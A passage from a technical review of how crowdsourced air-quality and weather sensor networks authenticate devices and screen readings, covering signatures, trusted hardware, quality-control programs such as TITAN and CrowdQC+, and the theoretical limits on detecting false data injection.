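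Encrypted transport is the easiest protection to add. HTTPS, the encryption ordinary websites use, stops people between the sensor and the server from reading or changing a message, if the sensor checks the server's certificate. It does not identify the sender, since an impostor can also open an encrypted connection. *Building a Low-Cost and State-of-the-Art IoT Security* therefore treats mutual authentication, where the device and server each prove their identity, as essential for any networked device. OPENAIR's *Cybersecurity for air quality monitoring networks* (2023), an Australian factsheet, also lists authentication and secure identity management among the technologies these networks need.

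Giving each device a secret key supplies the missing identification. In its simplest form, the key is a long random number that the device sends with every message, like a password. Nobody can guess it the way they might guess a MAC address. But on an unencrypted connection, anyone who sees one message can read the key, so openSenseMap's maintainers also wanted encryption.

Signing each reading avoids sending the key at all. The device uses it to calculate a short code from the message:

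$$t = F_k(d, n, x)$$

Here $F$ is a keyed hash function, $k$ the secret key, $d$ the device's identity, $n$ a counter that goes up by one each time, and $x$ the reading. The server recomputes the code with the same key and rejects the message if the two codes differ. Someone who changes a reading from 5 to 55 cannot work out the new code without $k$. The counter prevents replay, because the server can reject any number it has already accepted. The user who raised the problem at openSenseMap built a simpler scheme of this kind for another project and found that it ran well on a basic Arduino board. That scheme had no counter, and according to its documentation, someone could intercept a set of readings and upload it again. On the Arduino it used MD5, an old hash function that cryptographers no longer consider safe, although the server could also check codes made with stronger functions.

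Only someone who holds the key can check a keyed hash, and anyone who holds the key could also forge a reading. With a digital signature, the device signs each reading with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If an archive keeps the signatures, people who train models on old data can check years later that nobody has altered a reading, even if they don't trust the archive's operator. They can't check values that have been averaged or interpolated onto a grid this way, because the signatures cover only the original readings.

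Proof of where a reading came from depends on keeping the device's private key secret, and anyone who has the device can often copy a key from ordinary memory. Protected hardware stores the key in a chip that can sign messages but is designed never to release the key. Each identity then requires a physical chip, so inventing a thousand contributors becomes expensive.

The strongest remedy is remote attestation. The protected chip signs a fingerprint of the software running on the device, and the server compares it with the approved version. Secure boot is a related check on the device itself, which will not start if somebody has altered its software.

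*On Security of TrustZone-M-Based IoT Systems* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an air-quality sensor called STAIR, built with secure boot, mutual authentication and signed updates. When the researchers changed a single byte of its start-up software, the device halted. The start-up check took about 3 seconds on the main chip and 67 seconds when a separate security chip did the calculation. Sending an encrypted message and receiving a reply took 1.3 seconds on average. These delays hardly matter for a sensor that seldom restarts and reports every minute or two. The University of Central Florida's *A secure trustworthy and reliable air quality monitoring system* describes the wider project behind STAIR, which also plans to send measurements of the device's state to a remote verifier.

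Approved software can still contain mistakes. Luo and colleagues examined five example programs from the manufacturer of STAIR's main chip and found security flaws in three. If an attacker exploits a flaw while the software is running, a fingerprint taken at start-up will still match the approved version.

### A trusted sensing device and what it cost

Dua, Bulusu and colleagues built a small sensor with protected hardware and measured the overhead in *Combating Software and Sybil Attacks to Data Integrity in Crowd-Sourced Embedded Systems* (2014). They designed it for volunteers who carry sensors and upload readings through their phones. The device contains a Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip that holds a private key. It has no internet connection of its own, so it sends signed readings to the phone by Bluetooth. The researchers permanently disabled the usual ways of reprogramming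 it. Before assigning the device a task, the server requests a signed statement of its software version from the chip. Each reading also carries a sequence number so that replayed readings can be detected.

The phone needs a separate safeguard. To save energy, it may average ten readings and send only the result, which the sensor has not signed. A dishonest owner could therefore make the phone send any average. In the protocol that Dua and colleagues propose, the phone sends the average before the server decides at random whether to demand the ten signed readings behind it, so the phone cannot change the average in response to a check. The server recalculates the average from the signed readings and can reject all further data from the phone if the two figures do not match.

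Suppose the phone falsifies each average with probability $p$ and the server checks each with probability $q$, independently. Each average then exposes the phone with probability $pq$, and the expected number of averages up to and including the one that exposes it is

$$E = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-pq)^{n-1}\,pq = \frac{1}{pq}.$$

If a share $p$ of a phone's averages are false and the server checks a share $q$ of them, it receives an expected $1/q$ false averages by the time it detects the phone, whatever the value of $p$. If it checks one in five, the expected number is five, however rarely the phone cheats. The experimental results were close to this. With a fifth of the averages checked, the server detected the phone within the first six false ones, whether the phone falsified 10 per cent or 50 per cent of its averages.

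Five is only the expected number, and the chance that the first six false averages all escape a check is $0.8^6$, or about 26 per cent. Random checks work well against habitual cheating but poorly against someone who needs one false value at the right moment, because a single false average has an 80 per cent chance of going unchecked. The server could reduce this risk by checking every average when a lot depends on the result.

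Signing a reading took 1.72 seconds and sending it took another 0.3, so the device could report at most about once every two seconds. It used three times as much energy as it would without security, but half as much as when software did the same cryptography. Based on the measured currents, it was projected to run for more than 80 days on three batteries while reporting one temperature every 30 seconds. Energy is hardly an issue for a sensor plugged into the wall. A PurpleAir device draws 180 milliamperes continuously and reports every two minutes, whereas the trusted device drew 50 milliamperes for less than two seconds per signature.

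Price was a bigger obstacle. The prototype's hardware cost about $300 in 2010, although the security chip cost only about $6 when bought by the thousand. Dua and colleagues expected mass production to bring the whole device below $50. Most of the expense probably came from building only a few special devices, not from the chip.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows which device sent a reading, but not whether anyone interfered with the air around it. If someone did heat the thermometer at the Paris airport, even the best-protected key would have authenticated the false temperature. Dua and colleagues exclude this kind of manipulation from their guarantees, giving the example of drivers who agree to go slowly so that a road looks congested. They believe falsification is much less likely when it requires interfering with the physical world instead of a program. Their argument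 is convincing for an attack on a thousand sensors, since each would need a visit, but less convincing when money depends on one thermometer.

Authentication may not protect even the device's own measurements. In the PurpleAir sensor that Gao and colleagues opened, the particle counters are separate parts that send their results to the main chip. A key in that chip would authenticate any values it received, even if no working counter had produced them.

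Location is harder to prove than identity. In their 2018 audit, Luo and colleagues considered three ways to check a sensor's declared location. Satellite positioning may fail indoors, and a determined owner could replace the receiver with a fake. An internet address gives only a rough location. They preferred to estimate the position from nearby Wi-Fi networks, using protected firmware to collect the information. But confirming the address doesn't rule out poor placement, such as beside a kitchen vent.

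The reliability of a signing key depends on how the network issues it. If a network gives a key to anyone who registers, as the GQ Electronics map did with its account numbers, people can sign readings from instruments that do not exist.

*Securing home automation Systems against Sensor Manipulation* (Treytl, Huber and colleagues, 2020) proposed combining several sensors with metadata to counter manipulation of the sensors themselves, a problem that had received little research at the time. Authentication makes comparisons between sensors more useful because the operator can be confident that neighbouring readings come from different devices, although one person may own them all. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025) describes how contributors to AirCasting, a community network of portable air-quality sensors, calibrate their devices against reference standards, compare measurements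 taken nearby at the same time and discuss odd readings in public. These checks could expose a manipulated sensor even if all its signatures are valid, provided someone nearby looks into its readings.

### The cost to volunteers and their privacy

Even encryption can be difficult for home-built sensors. Sensor.Community says its usual kit has so little memory that it can handle only small certificates and a few older encryption methods. aqi.eco, a website that accepts readings from such devices, once warned that it was about to change its certificate. Many devices had the old one built into their firmware and would no longer be able to connect. One manufacturer had an update ready, but Sensor.Community did not yet. As a workaround, aqi.eco told owners how to switch encryption off, which would let them keep sending readings but leave the data unprotected.

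Compulsory keys would cause a similar loss. Many sensors hang on balconies for years without attention, and their owners may not notice a request to install new firmware. If these stations dropped out, the remaining ones would have fewer neighbours to be checked against, so the network could become worse at spotting faults even though it was more secure against impersonation.

Protected hardware also conflicts with the way people build and use these devices. Secure boot normally accepts only software that the manufacturer has signed, and nobody can reprogram the device that Dua and colleagues built. A volunteer who wanted to fix a bug or attach another sensor would have to ask permission or do without authentication. The common Sensor.Community board uses the same type of chip as the PurpleAir device in the firmware audit, and that chip has no built-in hardware security. New software could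 let the board sign readings, but would not stop its owner from extracting the key.

A board may be recognizable without a special chip. *Single-board Device Individual Authentication based on Hardware Performance and Autoencoder Transformer Models* (2023) proposes training a model on the normal performance of one board's components, so that measurements from another board, even of the same design, stand out. The paper presents this as an additional layer of security. The method is probably weak against a dishonest owner, because the owner controls the software that supplies the measurements.

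A more practical compromise is to accept both trusted and untrusted devices and label them. Dua and colleagues suggest using readings from trusted devices to calibrate or validate the others. A network could put protected sensors at a few well-chosen sites and label every published reading to show whether the server had authenticated it. Modellers could then decide how much weight to give unauthenticated readings, and volunteers could keep their home-built stations.

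Stronger proof of origin usually means collecting more information about the volunteer. A permanent key links everything a device has ever sent, and attestation can reveal what software its owner runs. Dua and colleagues limit the second problem by putting the security chip in the sensor rather than the phone, so it reports only on the sensor. They want participation to be voluntary, and cite a research app that recorded users' locations and calls and still had 10,000 active users. But those users had chosen to join, so the figure doesn't show how many people the data collection put off.

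Proof of location is probably the most intrusive, because a list of nearby Wi-Fi networks can identify a home. Keeping the location private may not hide it, since *To Share or Not to Share* shows that linking a sensor's readings with public data can reveal where the sensor is. A network's operator might use this method to check an owner's declared location, but anyone else who downloads the readings could use it to find the sensor.

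## Quality checks on working weather and air-quality networks

A correctly signed reading may still come from a thermometer in full sun or in a kitchen, so people who use public sensor data also test the values. Most tests are simple comparisons that check whether a reading is possible for the instrument, consistent with the sensor's recent readings, or roughly in line with other sensors nearby. Quality control programs run several tests in sequence and usually remove a reading that fails one before running the next.

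Two open-source programs for weather stations contain most of the standard tests. *TITAN automatic spatial quality control of meteorological in-situ observations* (Båserud, Lussana and colleagues, 2020) describes the one that the Norwegian Meteorological Institute uses for the temperature forecasts on its public website. The other, a package for city temperatures, needs no official measurements because it finds bad stations by comparing them with the rest. *CrowdQC+* (2021) tests it on a year of data from privately owned Netatmo stations in both Amsterdam and Toulouse.

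### Tests on a single device

A range test rejects values outside fixed limits. TITAN's limits for Scandinavia are −50 and 40 °C for temperature, and 0 and 100 millimetres for hourly rainfall. On a July day in Oslo in 2019, when the air was around 30 °C, this test removed about ten stations that reported more than 40 °C. But the test accepts false values that fall within the limits. Many Netatmo stations in Amsterdam reported steady temperatures just above 0 °C or around −20 °C, probably because they were in fridges or refrigerated warehouses, and TITAN's limits would have accepted both. Narrower limits for each month would reject a reading of −20 °C in July, but they would also reject some real record-breaking weather. Båserud and colleagues therefore treat a value outside the manufacturer's range as a gross error but one outside the seasonal range as a possible extreme.

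A step test flags a reading that differs too much from the one before. In the CrowdQC+ study, the professional stations used for comparison were checked with a step test that had a limit of 6 degrees for readings five minutes apart, 10 degrees for fifteen minutes and 20 degrees for an hour. Suppose someone warms a thermometer that reports every five minutes, and the readings run 12, 22, 22, 22, 12. The test flags the first 22 and the final 12, which is a true reading. The other two false readings pass because each equals the one before. If the readings had changed by five degrees at a time, none would have been flagged. In 2020, TITAN had no step test and did not use a station's past readings at all, a limitation its developers acknowledged.

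A stuck-value test flags readings that stay the same for too long. On the same professional stations, the limit was two hours without any change for five-minute readings and six hours for hourly ones. This catches a frozen sensor or a crude script that keeps sending one number, but a forger can evade it by adding a random decimal. The test can also wrongly flag rainfall data, since a working gauge repeats zero throughout a dry week.

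Some devices contain two sensors for the same quantity. Each PurpleAir unit has two particle counters, called channels A and B, though many other makes have only one. Illson and Barkjohn, in *A tuneable framework for outlier detection in PM2.5 air sensor networks* (2026), discard a reading if the channels differ by more than 5 micrograms per cubic metre and also by more than 70 per cent. Readings of 10 and 60 exceed both limits and are discarded. Readings of 4 and 8 pass because they differ by less than 5 micrograms, and readings of 100 and 140 pass because they differ by less than 70 per cent. The comparison works well when one counter breaks, but it does not detect barbecue smoke that reaches both counters or a unit that its owner has carried indoors. Anyone who fabricates the upload can also write two matching numbers.

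### Testing the declared location

If a Netatmo owner does not set a location properly, the system may assign one from the internet address, so several stations can have identical coordinates. CrowdQC+ removes these stations. In Amsterdam this removed 163 stations and 30 per cent of the data, far more than in Toulouse. Most of the removed stations showed no difference between summer and winter and so were probably indoors.

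TITAN compares a station's declared elevation with a terrain model. If the two differ by more than 500 metres, the Norwegian set-up uses the model's figure. The program assumes that air cools by 6.5 degrees per kilometre of height, so a 500-metre error in elevation would mean judging the station against a temperature that is wrong by 3.25 degrees.

Recorded locations also go out of date. Illson and Barkjohn found that 984 of the more than 18,000 sensors on the US government's Fire and Smoke Map moved over 250 metres at least once between April 2024 and February 2025. They gave a device a new identity for each position to keep the records of different places separate.

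None of these checks exposes a plausible false address. Another test in CrowdQC+ helps with one common case, a thermometer placed indoors. It correlates each station's readings over about a month with the median of all stations in the city. An indoor thermometer fails because it hardly follows the weather, but one in a garden across town from its stated address would probably pass.

### The neighbour check

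Suppose five neighbouring stations read 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14 °C, and the candidate reads 22 °C. The median of the neighbours is 12. Their distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 1. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when readings follow the usual bell curve. The candidate's score is then

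$$z = \frac{|22 - 12|}{1.48 \times 1} \approx 6.8.$$

With a limit of 3, the candidate clearly fails. But a reading as high as 16.4 °C would have passed, which gives a forger a margin of about four degrees. The margin grows when the neighbours disagree. When most of them agree exactly, the MAD is zero and the score is meaningless, so a working program needs a minimum value for the spread.

The median is useful because one bad neighbour hardly affects it. If the 14 were 30, as if that station stood in the sun, the candidate's score would still be 6.8. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation, which would rise to 15.6 and 8.1, the score would be only 0.8. CrowdQC+ therefore uses the median with a robust measure of spread similar to the MAD. TITAN uses the mean and standard deviation but repeats the check. With its limit of two standard deviations, the first round removes the station at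 30. The second round compares the candidate with the four remaining neighbours and removes it too.

Neither repair works when most of the neighbours are false, a problem that belongs to the theory of what detectors can achieve.

By default, CrowdQC+ looks for at least five neighbours within 3 kilometres of each station and corrects their temperatures for elevation. It removes stations that have too few neighbours, unless the user chooses to keep them. Its default cut-off rejects readings in the outer 5 per cent on each side of the expected distribution, so about one in ten genuine readings would fail if they followed that distribution exactly.

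TITAN follows its neighbour check with a more elaborate version, the spatial consistency test. The program divides the region into squares of about 100 kilometres and estimates how temperature changes with height in each. It then adjusts that estimate towards the surrounding stations, leaving out the one under test, to obtain a prediction $\hat{y}$ for the station's reading $y$. The reading fails if

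$$\frac{(y - \hat{y})^2}{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_{\hat{y}}^2} > T,$$

where the variances express how far the program expects the reading and the prediction to be from the truth. The limit $T$ is 12 for public stations that meet international standards, and 4 or 8 for the others. If both variances equal 1, a volunteer's reading can be 2.8 degrees off at the stricter limit, and an official one 4.9. This makes sense for faults, since official stations have fewer of them. But it also gives more room to someone who has gained control of an official station.

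MET Norway (2021) added random synthetic errors to real measurements to find out how large an error typically has to be before the test flags it. A deliberately falsified measurement would usually pass too if the change were smaller than that.

### How much the filters remove

These programs discard a great deal of data. The figures below come from different networks and different sequences of tests, so they can't be used to rank the programs.

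| Program | Data | Share removed or left without a usable value |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | Hourly temperatures, Scandinavia | 21% on average |
| CrowdQC+ | Netatmo temperatures, Amsterdam, 2019 | About 80% |
| CrowdQC+ | Netatmo temperatures, Toulouse, 2020 | Just over 70% |
| FILTER | PM2.5 from volunteer sensors, Europe, 2018–2023 | 47.5% |

Quality checks also remove readings that may be correct, so the removed share is not an estimate of how much data is false. Båserud and colleagues say that the overwhelming majority of volunteers' readings represent the weather, but they prefer to reject a doubtful one. CrowdQC+ removes isolated stations because nothing nearby can confirm their readings, and in the runs above it also removed stations with too many gaps. An earlier version without the new neighbour check kept 41 per cent of the data in Amsterdam and 55 per cent in Toulouse. CrowdQC+,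 the stricter version, brought the volunteers' temperatures closer to those of professional stations. After its main tests they were still warmer by about 0.5 degrees in Amsterdam and 0.8 in Toulouse, though part of this difference is probably real, since volunteers tend to mount their stations near buildings.

FILTER, the Norwegian sequence of tests for dust sensors, excludes many measurements at its final step, a comparison with reference stations. According to the European Commission, stopping one step earlier would have left nearly twice as many measurements per square kilometre, about 2,750 instead of 1,428. Many sensors lost their top rating only because no official station was near enough to check them. FILTER also corrects the readings it keeps. CitiObs reports that the correction cut the median error by over half on more than 400 sensors close to official stations.

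Doubtful data can be kept and treated as less certain. In the temperature study in south-west Germany, where unscreened volunteer stations made predictions worse, Bruns and colleagues gave each station a quality value $q$ between 0 and 1. They added an uncertainty proportional to $1/q^2$ to each station's reading, so halving a station's quality quadruples the added uncertainty. Their program raised or lowered $q$ for randomly chosen stations and kept the changes that made predictions more accurate.

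After training on four days in August, the program had an average error of 0.98°C on the next four days, compared with 1.12°C using official stations alone. When all the volunteer stations shared one lower weight, the error was 1.21°C, only slightly better than using them unscreened, so most of the gain came from weighting each station separately. Stations inside buildings gradually lost influence without a rule about buildings. But because the weights reflect past performance, an owner could get a high weight by reporting accurate data, then start falsifying it.

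### When sensors and official monitors honestly disagree

A low-cost sensor and a reference station may respond differently to the same air, which complicates using the station to check the sensor. *Spectral analysis approach for assessing the accuracy of low-cost air quality sensor* (Kumar, Senarathna and colleagues, 2023) compared nine PurpleAir sensors with five official monitors over two years in Cook County, which includes Chicago. The study split each device's hourly readings into cycles of different lengths and measured the strength of each cycle.

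The official and PurpleAir data both showed cycles of 4, 8, 12 and 24 hours. Kumar and colleagues attribute the eight-hour cycle to traffic because it was nearly 60 per cent weaker at weekends in the official data. In the PurpleAir data, after the standard correction for humidity, this cycle had about 17 per cent of the power it had in the official data. Power is proportional to the square of a swing's size, so the swings were about 40 per cent as large.

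This has two causes. The sensors are poor at detecting particles smaller than about 300 nanometres, and much of what traffic emits is smaller than that. The correction also multiplies every reading by 0.524, which by itself cuts the power of any cycle to about 27 per cent of its original value. Before correction, the eight-hour cycle was similar in the two networks.

For one sensor and one monitor within two kilometres of each other, the corrected readings differed significantly from the official ones on weekdays but not at weekends. A detector that judged the sensor by the monitor might therefore flag it on weekdays even though nothing was broken. None of the sensors stood right beside a monitor, so some of the disagreement may come from real differences between places. Still, an operator who tolerates this much disagreement will also miss a deliberate change of the same size. For example,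 a factory owner who hid short peaks in pollution would produce readings like those the sensors already give.

### Entropy and machine learning in wildfire smoke

Wildfire smoke makes quality checks harder still, because real concentrations can differ sharply over a few kilometres and change within an hour. Illson and Barkjohn wanted to flag broken sensors without flagging working ones at the edge of a plume. Their method first measures how much the readings from nearby sensors differ from one another.

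They sort each hourly reading into a category of an air-quality index, such as the six US categories from "good" to "hazardous". For each device and up to 20 of its nearest neighbours, they calculate the Shannon entropy, a measure of how mixed the categories are:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of devices in category $x$, and the logarithm is usually base 2. If every device is in the same category, $H$ is zero. The information content, $I = -\log_2 p(x_k)$, measures how unusual the candidate's category $x_k$ is. $D$ is the distance in categories between the candidate and the average of the others. It is needed because $H$ and $I$ depend only on how common the categories are, not on how far apart they are. The rule flags the candidate only if $H$ is low and both $I$ and $D$ are high.

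If nine of ten devices are in the lowest category and the candidate is in the highest, the entropy is 0.47, the information content is 3.3 and the distance is five categories. The later test on the whole network used a limit of 1.75 for both entropy and information content. Here the entropy is below this limit and the information content is above it, so the rule flags the candidate. If a smoke front crosses the area and two devices fall in each of five categories, the entropy rises to 2.3, above the limit, and the rule flags no device. This avoids flagging correct readings at the front, but the rule also misses any false reading sent at that moment.

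#### Simulated faults

To tune the rule, Illson and Barkjohn used records from 11 smoke events in 2024 and 2025, at ten places from Los Angeles, with 553 sensors, to Duluth in Minnesota, with 13. They chose 176 devices and gave each of them five simulated faults in turn, which made 880 test records. The faults lasted between 8 and 48 hours:

- a value fixed at a high level, with gaps
- an outage followed by lower readings, as when someone takes a sensor indoors
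- a value that never changes
- readings inflated by 75 to 100 per cent
- rapid, erratic noise

The rule caught the fixed high value most often, flagging it at least once in 98.5 per cent of cases, and the inflated readings least often, at 82.8 per cent. These figures overstate how well the rule works, because they leave out faults too small to change a reading's category and count a fault as caught if it was flagged once under any of the settings tried. The rule flagged few honest readings, about 1 per cent on average.

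Illson and Barkjohn then trained a machine-learning model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They gave it the rule's results, how much the readings had changed over three hours, how often the device had dropped out over six, and how both compared with the neighbours. They scored the two methods by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a detector misses faults or raises false alarms. Over all the altered hours, the best model scored 0.88 and the rule 0.42. The rule did better on the roughly two-thirds of faults that clearly changed a reading's category, scoring 0.87 to the model's 0.45. The model was better at subtle faults, but its versions also flagged an average of 15 per cent of unaltered readings.

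#### Nine months on the whole network

They next ran four versions of each method on data from 19,562 devices in the United States and Canada, from January to September 2025. They examined 465 of the flagged episodes by hand, with graphs of the neighbours, maps and satellite records of fires. For each one they decided whether the device was faulty, whether something very local had affected it, such as a bonfire, or whether the method had flagged a good sensor by mistake. The mistakes became rarer the longer a flag lasted:

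| Consecutive hours flagged | Mistaken flags, entropy rule | Mistaken flags, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 51% |
| 2 | 20% | 32% |
| 3 | 6% | 15% |
| 7–12 | 15% | 20% |
| 13–16 | 0% | 4% |
| More than 24 | 0% | 3% |

Some of these rows are based on few cases, with only 13 for the rule's one-hour flags, but the trend is clear. A flag's length also helps to distinguish the causes. Of the rule's three-hour flags, 76 per cent came from very local events, while nearly all those lasting more than 24 hours came from faulty devices. Illson and Barkjohn suggest ignoring flags shorter than three hours for public health messages, and those shorter than about twelve hours for research that needs local detail.

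Waiting to see whether a fault persists is sensible with broken sensors, because most of them stay broken. It would be a poor defence against someone who holds smoke to an inlet for an hour, or who briefly warms a thermometer, as someone may have done in Paris.

Nobody visited the devices for the hand check, so its labels are informed judgements. It covered only flagged episodes, so it shows how often a flag was right but not how many bad sensors went unflagged. In the public review of *A tuneable framework for outlier detection in PM2.5 air sensor networks*, one referee asked for a comparison with a simpler method, such as the difference between a reading and its neighbours' average. The June 2026 version has no such comparison, so it does not show how much the entropy calculation adds. Illson replied in September that the manuscript had been changed in response to the comments.

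### Why smoke makes honest sensors look wrong

Half of the flags were mistaken when smoke covered only part of a neighbourhood, compared with 15 per cent when it covered the whole area and 14 per cent when there was none. Counting only flags that lasted more than three hours reduced the figures to 37, 11 and 5 per cent. The sample for local smoke was only 32 episodes. The 50 per cent is a share of flags, so it does not mean that the methods rejected half of the working sensors in local smoke. A referee nevertheless called the result concerning, because local detail is a main reason for having cheap sensors.

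In one case, the entropy rule wrongly flagged a working sensor near Port Alberni, British Columbia, for two hours. Smoke from the Mount Underwood fire was sinking to the ground at that sensor but not at its neighbours. The XGBoost model did not flag it, perhaps because the sensor's recent readings had risen and fallen in a way that a broken one's would not.

Terrain can have the same effect without a wildfire. In one pair of valleys, smoke from wood stoves stayed in the western valley on winter nights. The only sensor in the eastern valley correctly reported clean air, but the method often flagged it because its 16 neighbours included sensors across the ridge. When Illson and Barkjohn linked sensors along the valleys instead of in a straight line, the eastern sensor had only one neighbour left. This ended the false alarms, but a single neighbour provides little evidence for checking the sensor's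 readings.

During a dust storm near St Louis, the official monitors recorded the dust, but readings from the PurpleAir sensors around them stayed low because the sensors' counters do not measure large particles well. The correct instruments were therefore the outliers, because a neighbour check relies on sensors making independent errors, and hundreds of devices with the same part can all be wrong together.

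Smoke sometimes makes detection easier. A sensor that has hung indoors for months may match its neighbours while the air outside is clean, but when smoke arrives, their readings rise and its reading does not. During widespread smoke, 74 per cent of flags lasting more than three hours came from faulty devices, compared with only 11 per cent during local smoke.

### Faults as a stand-in for fraud

All these tests are designed to detect faults. Båserud and colleagues say TITAN should find large errors from broken sensors or data handling, persistent biases, and accurate readings that do not represent the surrounding area. They do not list deliberate falsification. They set several of TITAN's limits by trial and error on ordinary data. The other programs were also judged on ordinary data, mostly by how closely the filtered readings match official ones. That is a fair test for a weather map, but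 one forged hour hardly changes the average error over a year, so a program could score well and still miss every forgery.

To measure how well quality checks detect fraud, researchers need readings they know are fraudulent, and almost no network has any. The clearest known examples are the radiation readings around New York, but the operator of the map that showed them deleted them. Even for faults, Illson and Barkjohn had no comprehensive set of confirmed bad sensors, so they had to simulate them.

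Some results probably carry over to manipulated data, because the tests use only the numbers. A thermometer that someone has heated by ten degrees gives readings much like those of one in the sun, and the neighbour check should flag both. The inflated readings in the 2026 study resemble a scaling attack, and they were the hardest of the five faults for the rule to find. Under the US index, doubling a reading from 15 to 30 micrograms leaves it in the category "moderate", so the rule would not detect the change. But a person, unlike a broken sensor, can adapt to the test. The thresholds and code of TITAN and CrowdQC+ are public, so a forger could run the programs on false data before submitting it. Separate experiments are needed to measure how detectors perform against data designed to evade them.

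### When the filter deletes a real extreme

Stricter limits would narrow the range of false values that could pass, but they would also remove more true readings, especially those from rare events. Kumar and colleagues discarded PurpleAir readings above 70 micrograms per cubic metre as probable errors. That may have been reasonable for their part of Illinois in those years. In a wildfire region, the same limit would remove the hours with the worst pollution, since the US "hazardous" category starts at 225.5.

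A thunderstorm over Oslo on the night of 3 August 2019 shows how a quality check may flag correct rain readings. Within a few kilometres, the hourly total rose from 0 to 42 millimetres. TITAN compared the gauges with weather radar, which had a resolution of 3 kilometres and blurred the storm's sharp western edge. The program flagged some gauges there that reported no rain, although Båserud and colleagues think some of them may have been right. Without the dry gauges, a map would show the storm as wider than it was. The rain tests were on trial, and the institute did not yet use them in its forecasts.

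Overall accuracy figures can hide such losses. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 readings come from inside a smoke plume, and a filter deletes only those five. It keeps 99.5 per cent of the data, and its average error may even fall because the hardest readings to predict are gone. A model trained on the remaining readings would have no data from the plume. Detecting the loss would require scoring the filter separately on extreme events, as Illson and Barkjohn did for smoke.

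Båserud and colleagues call extremes "critically important data" and argue that automatic tests should free experts to examine them. TITAN records which test each reading failed, so an expert could look first at readings that failed only a comparison with their neighbours. But in 2020 the institute was still working on connecting the program to its human quality control.

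## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Agreement among neighbouring stations is evidence that a reading is true only if most of those stations report correctly. Tuning a neighbour check cannot remove this weakness, which follows from the mathematics of error correction. Most of the theory comes from research on power grids, control systems and peer-to-peer computing, but it applies to any set of overlapping measurements.

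### The majority limit

In the earlier example, the five neighbours report 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14 °C, and the false candidate reports 22. Suppose an attacker takes over the neighbours one at a time, starting with the warmest, and makes each report 22 as well. The check rejects the candidate if its score, the distance from the neighbours' median relative to their spread, exceeds 3.

| Neighbours replaced | Neighbours' readings | Median | Candidate's score |
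|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 11, 12, 12, 13, 22 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 11, 12, 12, 22, 22 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 11, 12, 22, 22, 22 | 22 | 0 |

Two false neighbours do not change the score. With a third, the false reading of 22 passes, and an honest station reporting 12 fails because it is ten degrees from the median of its own neighbours.

When two of the candidate's neighbours are replaced, three of the six stations are false, including the candidate. Each false station has three honest neighbours and two false ones, and each honest station has three false neighbours and two honest ones, so all six fail and the program flags them all. The operator knows that something is wrong but can't tell from the readings which three stations are false.

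Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a general version of this limit. They consider $p$ sensors that observe a system changing over time:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t$$

Here $x_t$ contains the quantities to be estimated, $A$ describes how they change, and $C$ describes what each sensor measures. $e_t$ contains the false amounts and is zero for every sensor that has not been attacked. A method can recover $x$ exactly under every possible attack on $q$ of the $p$ sensors only if $q$ is less than $p/2$. For almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, recovery is possible up to this limit, so a network of five or six sensors can tolerate two false ones.

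If half the sensors' readings fit one state of the world and the other half fit another, an attacker controlling either half could have produced the same readings. No calculation on those readings can determine which half the attacker controls.

The result assumes that the operator knows $A$ and $C$ exactly and that honest sensors make no errors. It also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout and may add errors of any size. Under these assumptions, collecting data over more time steps can increase the number of false sensors that the operator can correct, but only until there are as many time steps as unknown quantities.

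The total number of sensors in a network can also overstate how well it is protected against false data. Errors from $q$ false sensors can be corrected if and only if any difference between two possible states shows up in more than $2q$ sensors. Correcting one false sensor therefore requires at least three sensors that respond to the quantity in question. The thousands of devices on openSenseMap don't help if only two are close enough to register smoke in a particular street.

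An operator can detect attacks on more sensors than they can correct. Tang, Kuijper and colleagues (2017), in *Linear system security*, define a system's security index as the smallest number of sensors that a change in the system's behaviour can affect. In their example, seven sensors have an index of five. If an attacker controls one or two of them, the operator can detect the attack and recover the true values. With three or four, the operator can still detect the attack but may not be able to tell which correction is right. With five or more, the attack may go undetected. Six thermometers measuring the same temperature have an index of six, which is why three false ones raised an alarm but nobody could tell which readings were true.

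Tang and colleagues also leave out measurement noise. With noise, a minority of false sensors can shift the median. If an attacker changes the 11 and one of the 12s among the original neighbours to 14, the median rises from 12 to 14, though no reading lies outside the original range. As long as most readings are genuine, the median stays between the lowest and highest genuine values, so it protects a map against absurd values but not against a modest bias.

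Even below the limit, finding the false sensors can be slow. The ideal method is to find the smallest set of sensors whose falsification would explain the data, but no known algorithm does this quickly in every case for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues therefore use a simplified method that computers can run efficiently, though it may correct fewer false sensors. For several thermometers measuring one temperature, the simplified method gives the median.

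Engineers often assume that attackers stay below the limit. In *Security Defense of Large-scale Networks Under False Data Injection Attacks*, Suo, Chai and colleagues (2022) let the attacker switch targets from moment to moment, but still assume that at most half of any sensor's neighbours are under attack. This is reasonable for a company that owns and guards its sensors, but it may not hold on an open platform, and nobody can verify it from the readings alone. Outside knowledge can help. For example, a range test based on Oslo's climate would reject a January reading of 22 °C even if every station in the city reported it.

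### Stealthy injection

Many detectors fit a model to all the readings at once and then check how much the model leaves unexplained. Suppose the readings follow

$$y = Hx + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ contains the unknown quantities and the matrix $H$ gives the reading each sensor should produce for any $x$. The program finds the best-fitting estimate $\hat{x}$ and calculates the residual, $r = y - H\hat{x}$. A large residual triggers an alarm.

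An attacker can choose any change $c$ in the unknown quantities and add $a = Hc$ to the readings. The usual estimate is a weighted least-squares fit, $\hat{x} = Ky$, with $K = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}W$, where $W$ gives more weight to more precise sensors. Multiplying out shows that $KH$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = K(y + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

$$r_{\text{new}} = y + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = y - H\hat{x} = r.$$

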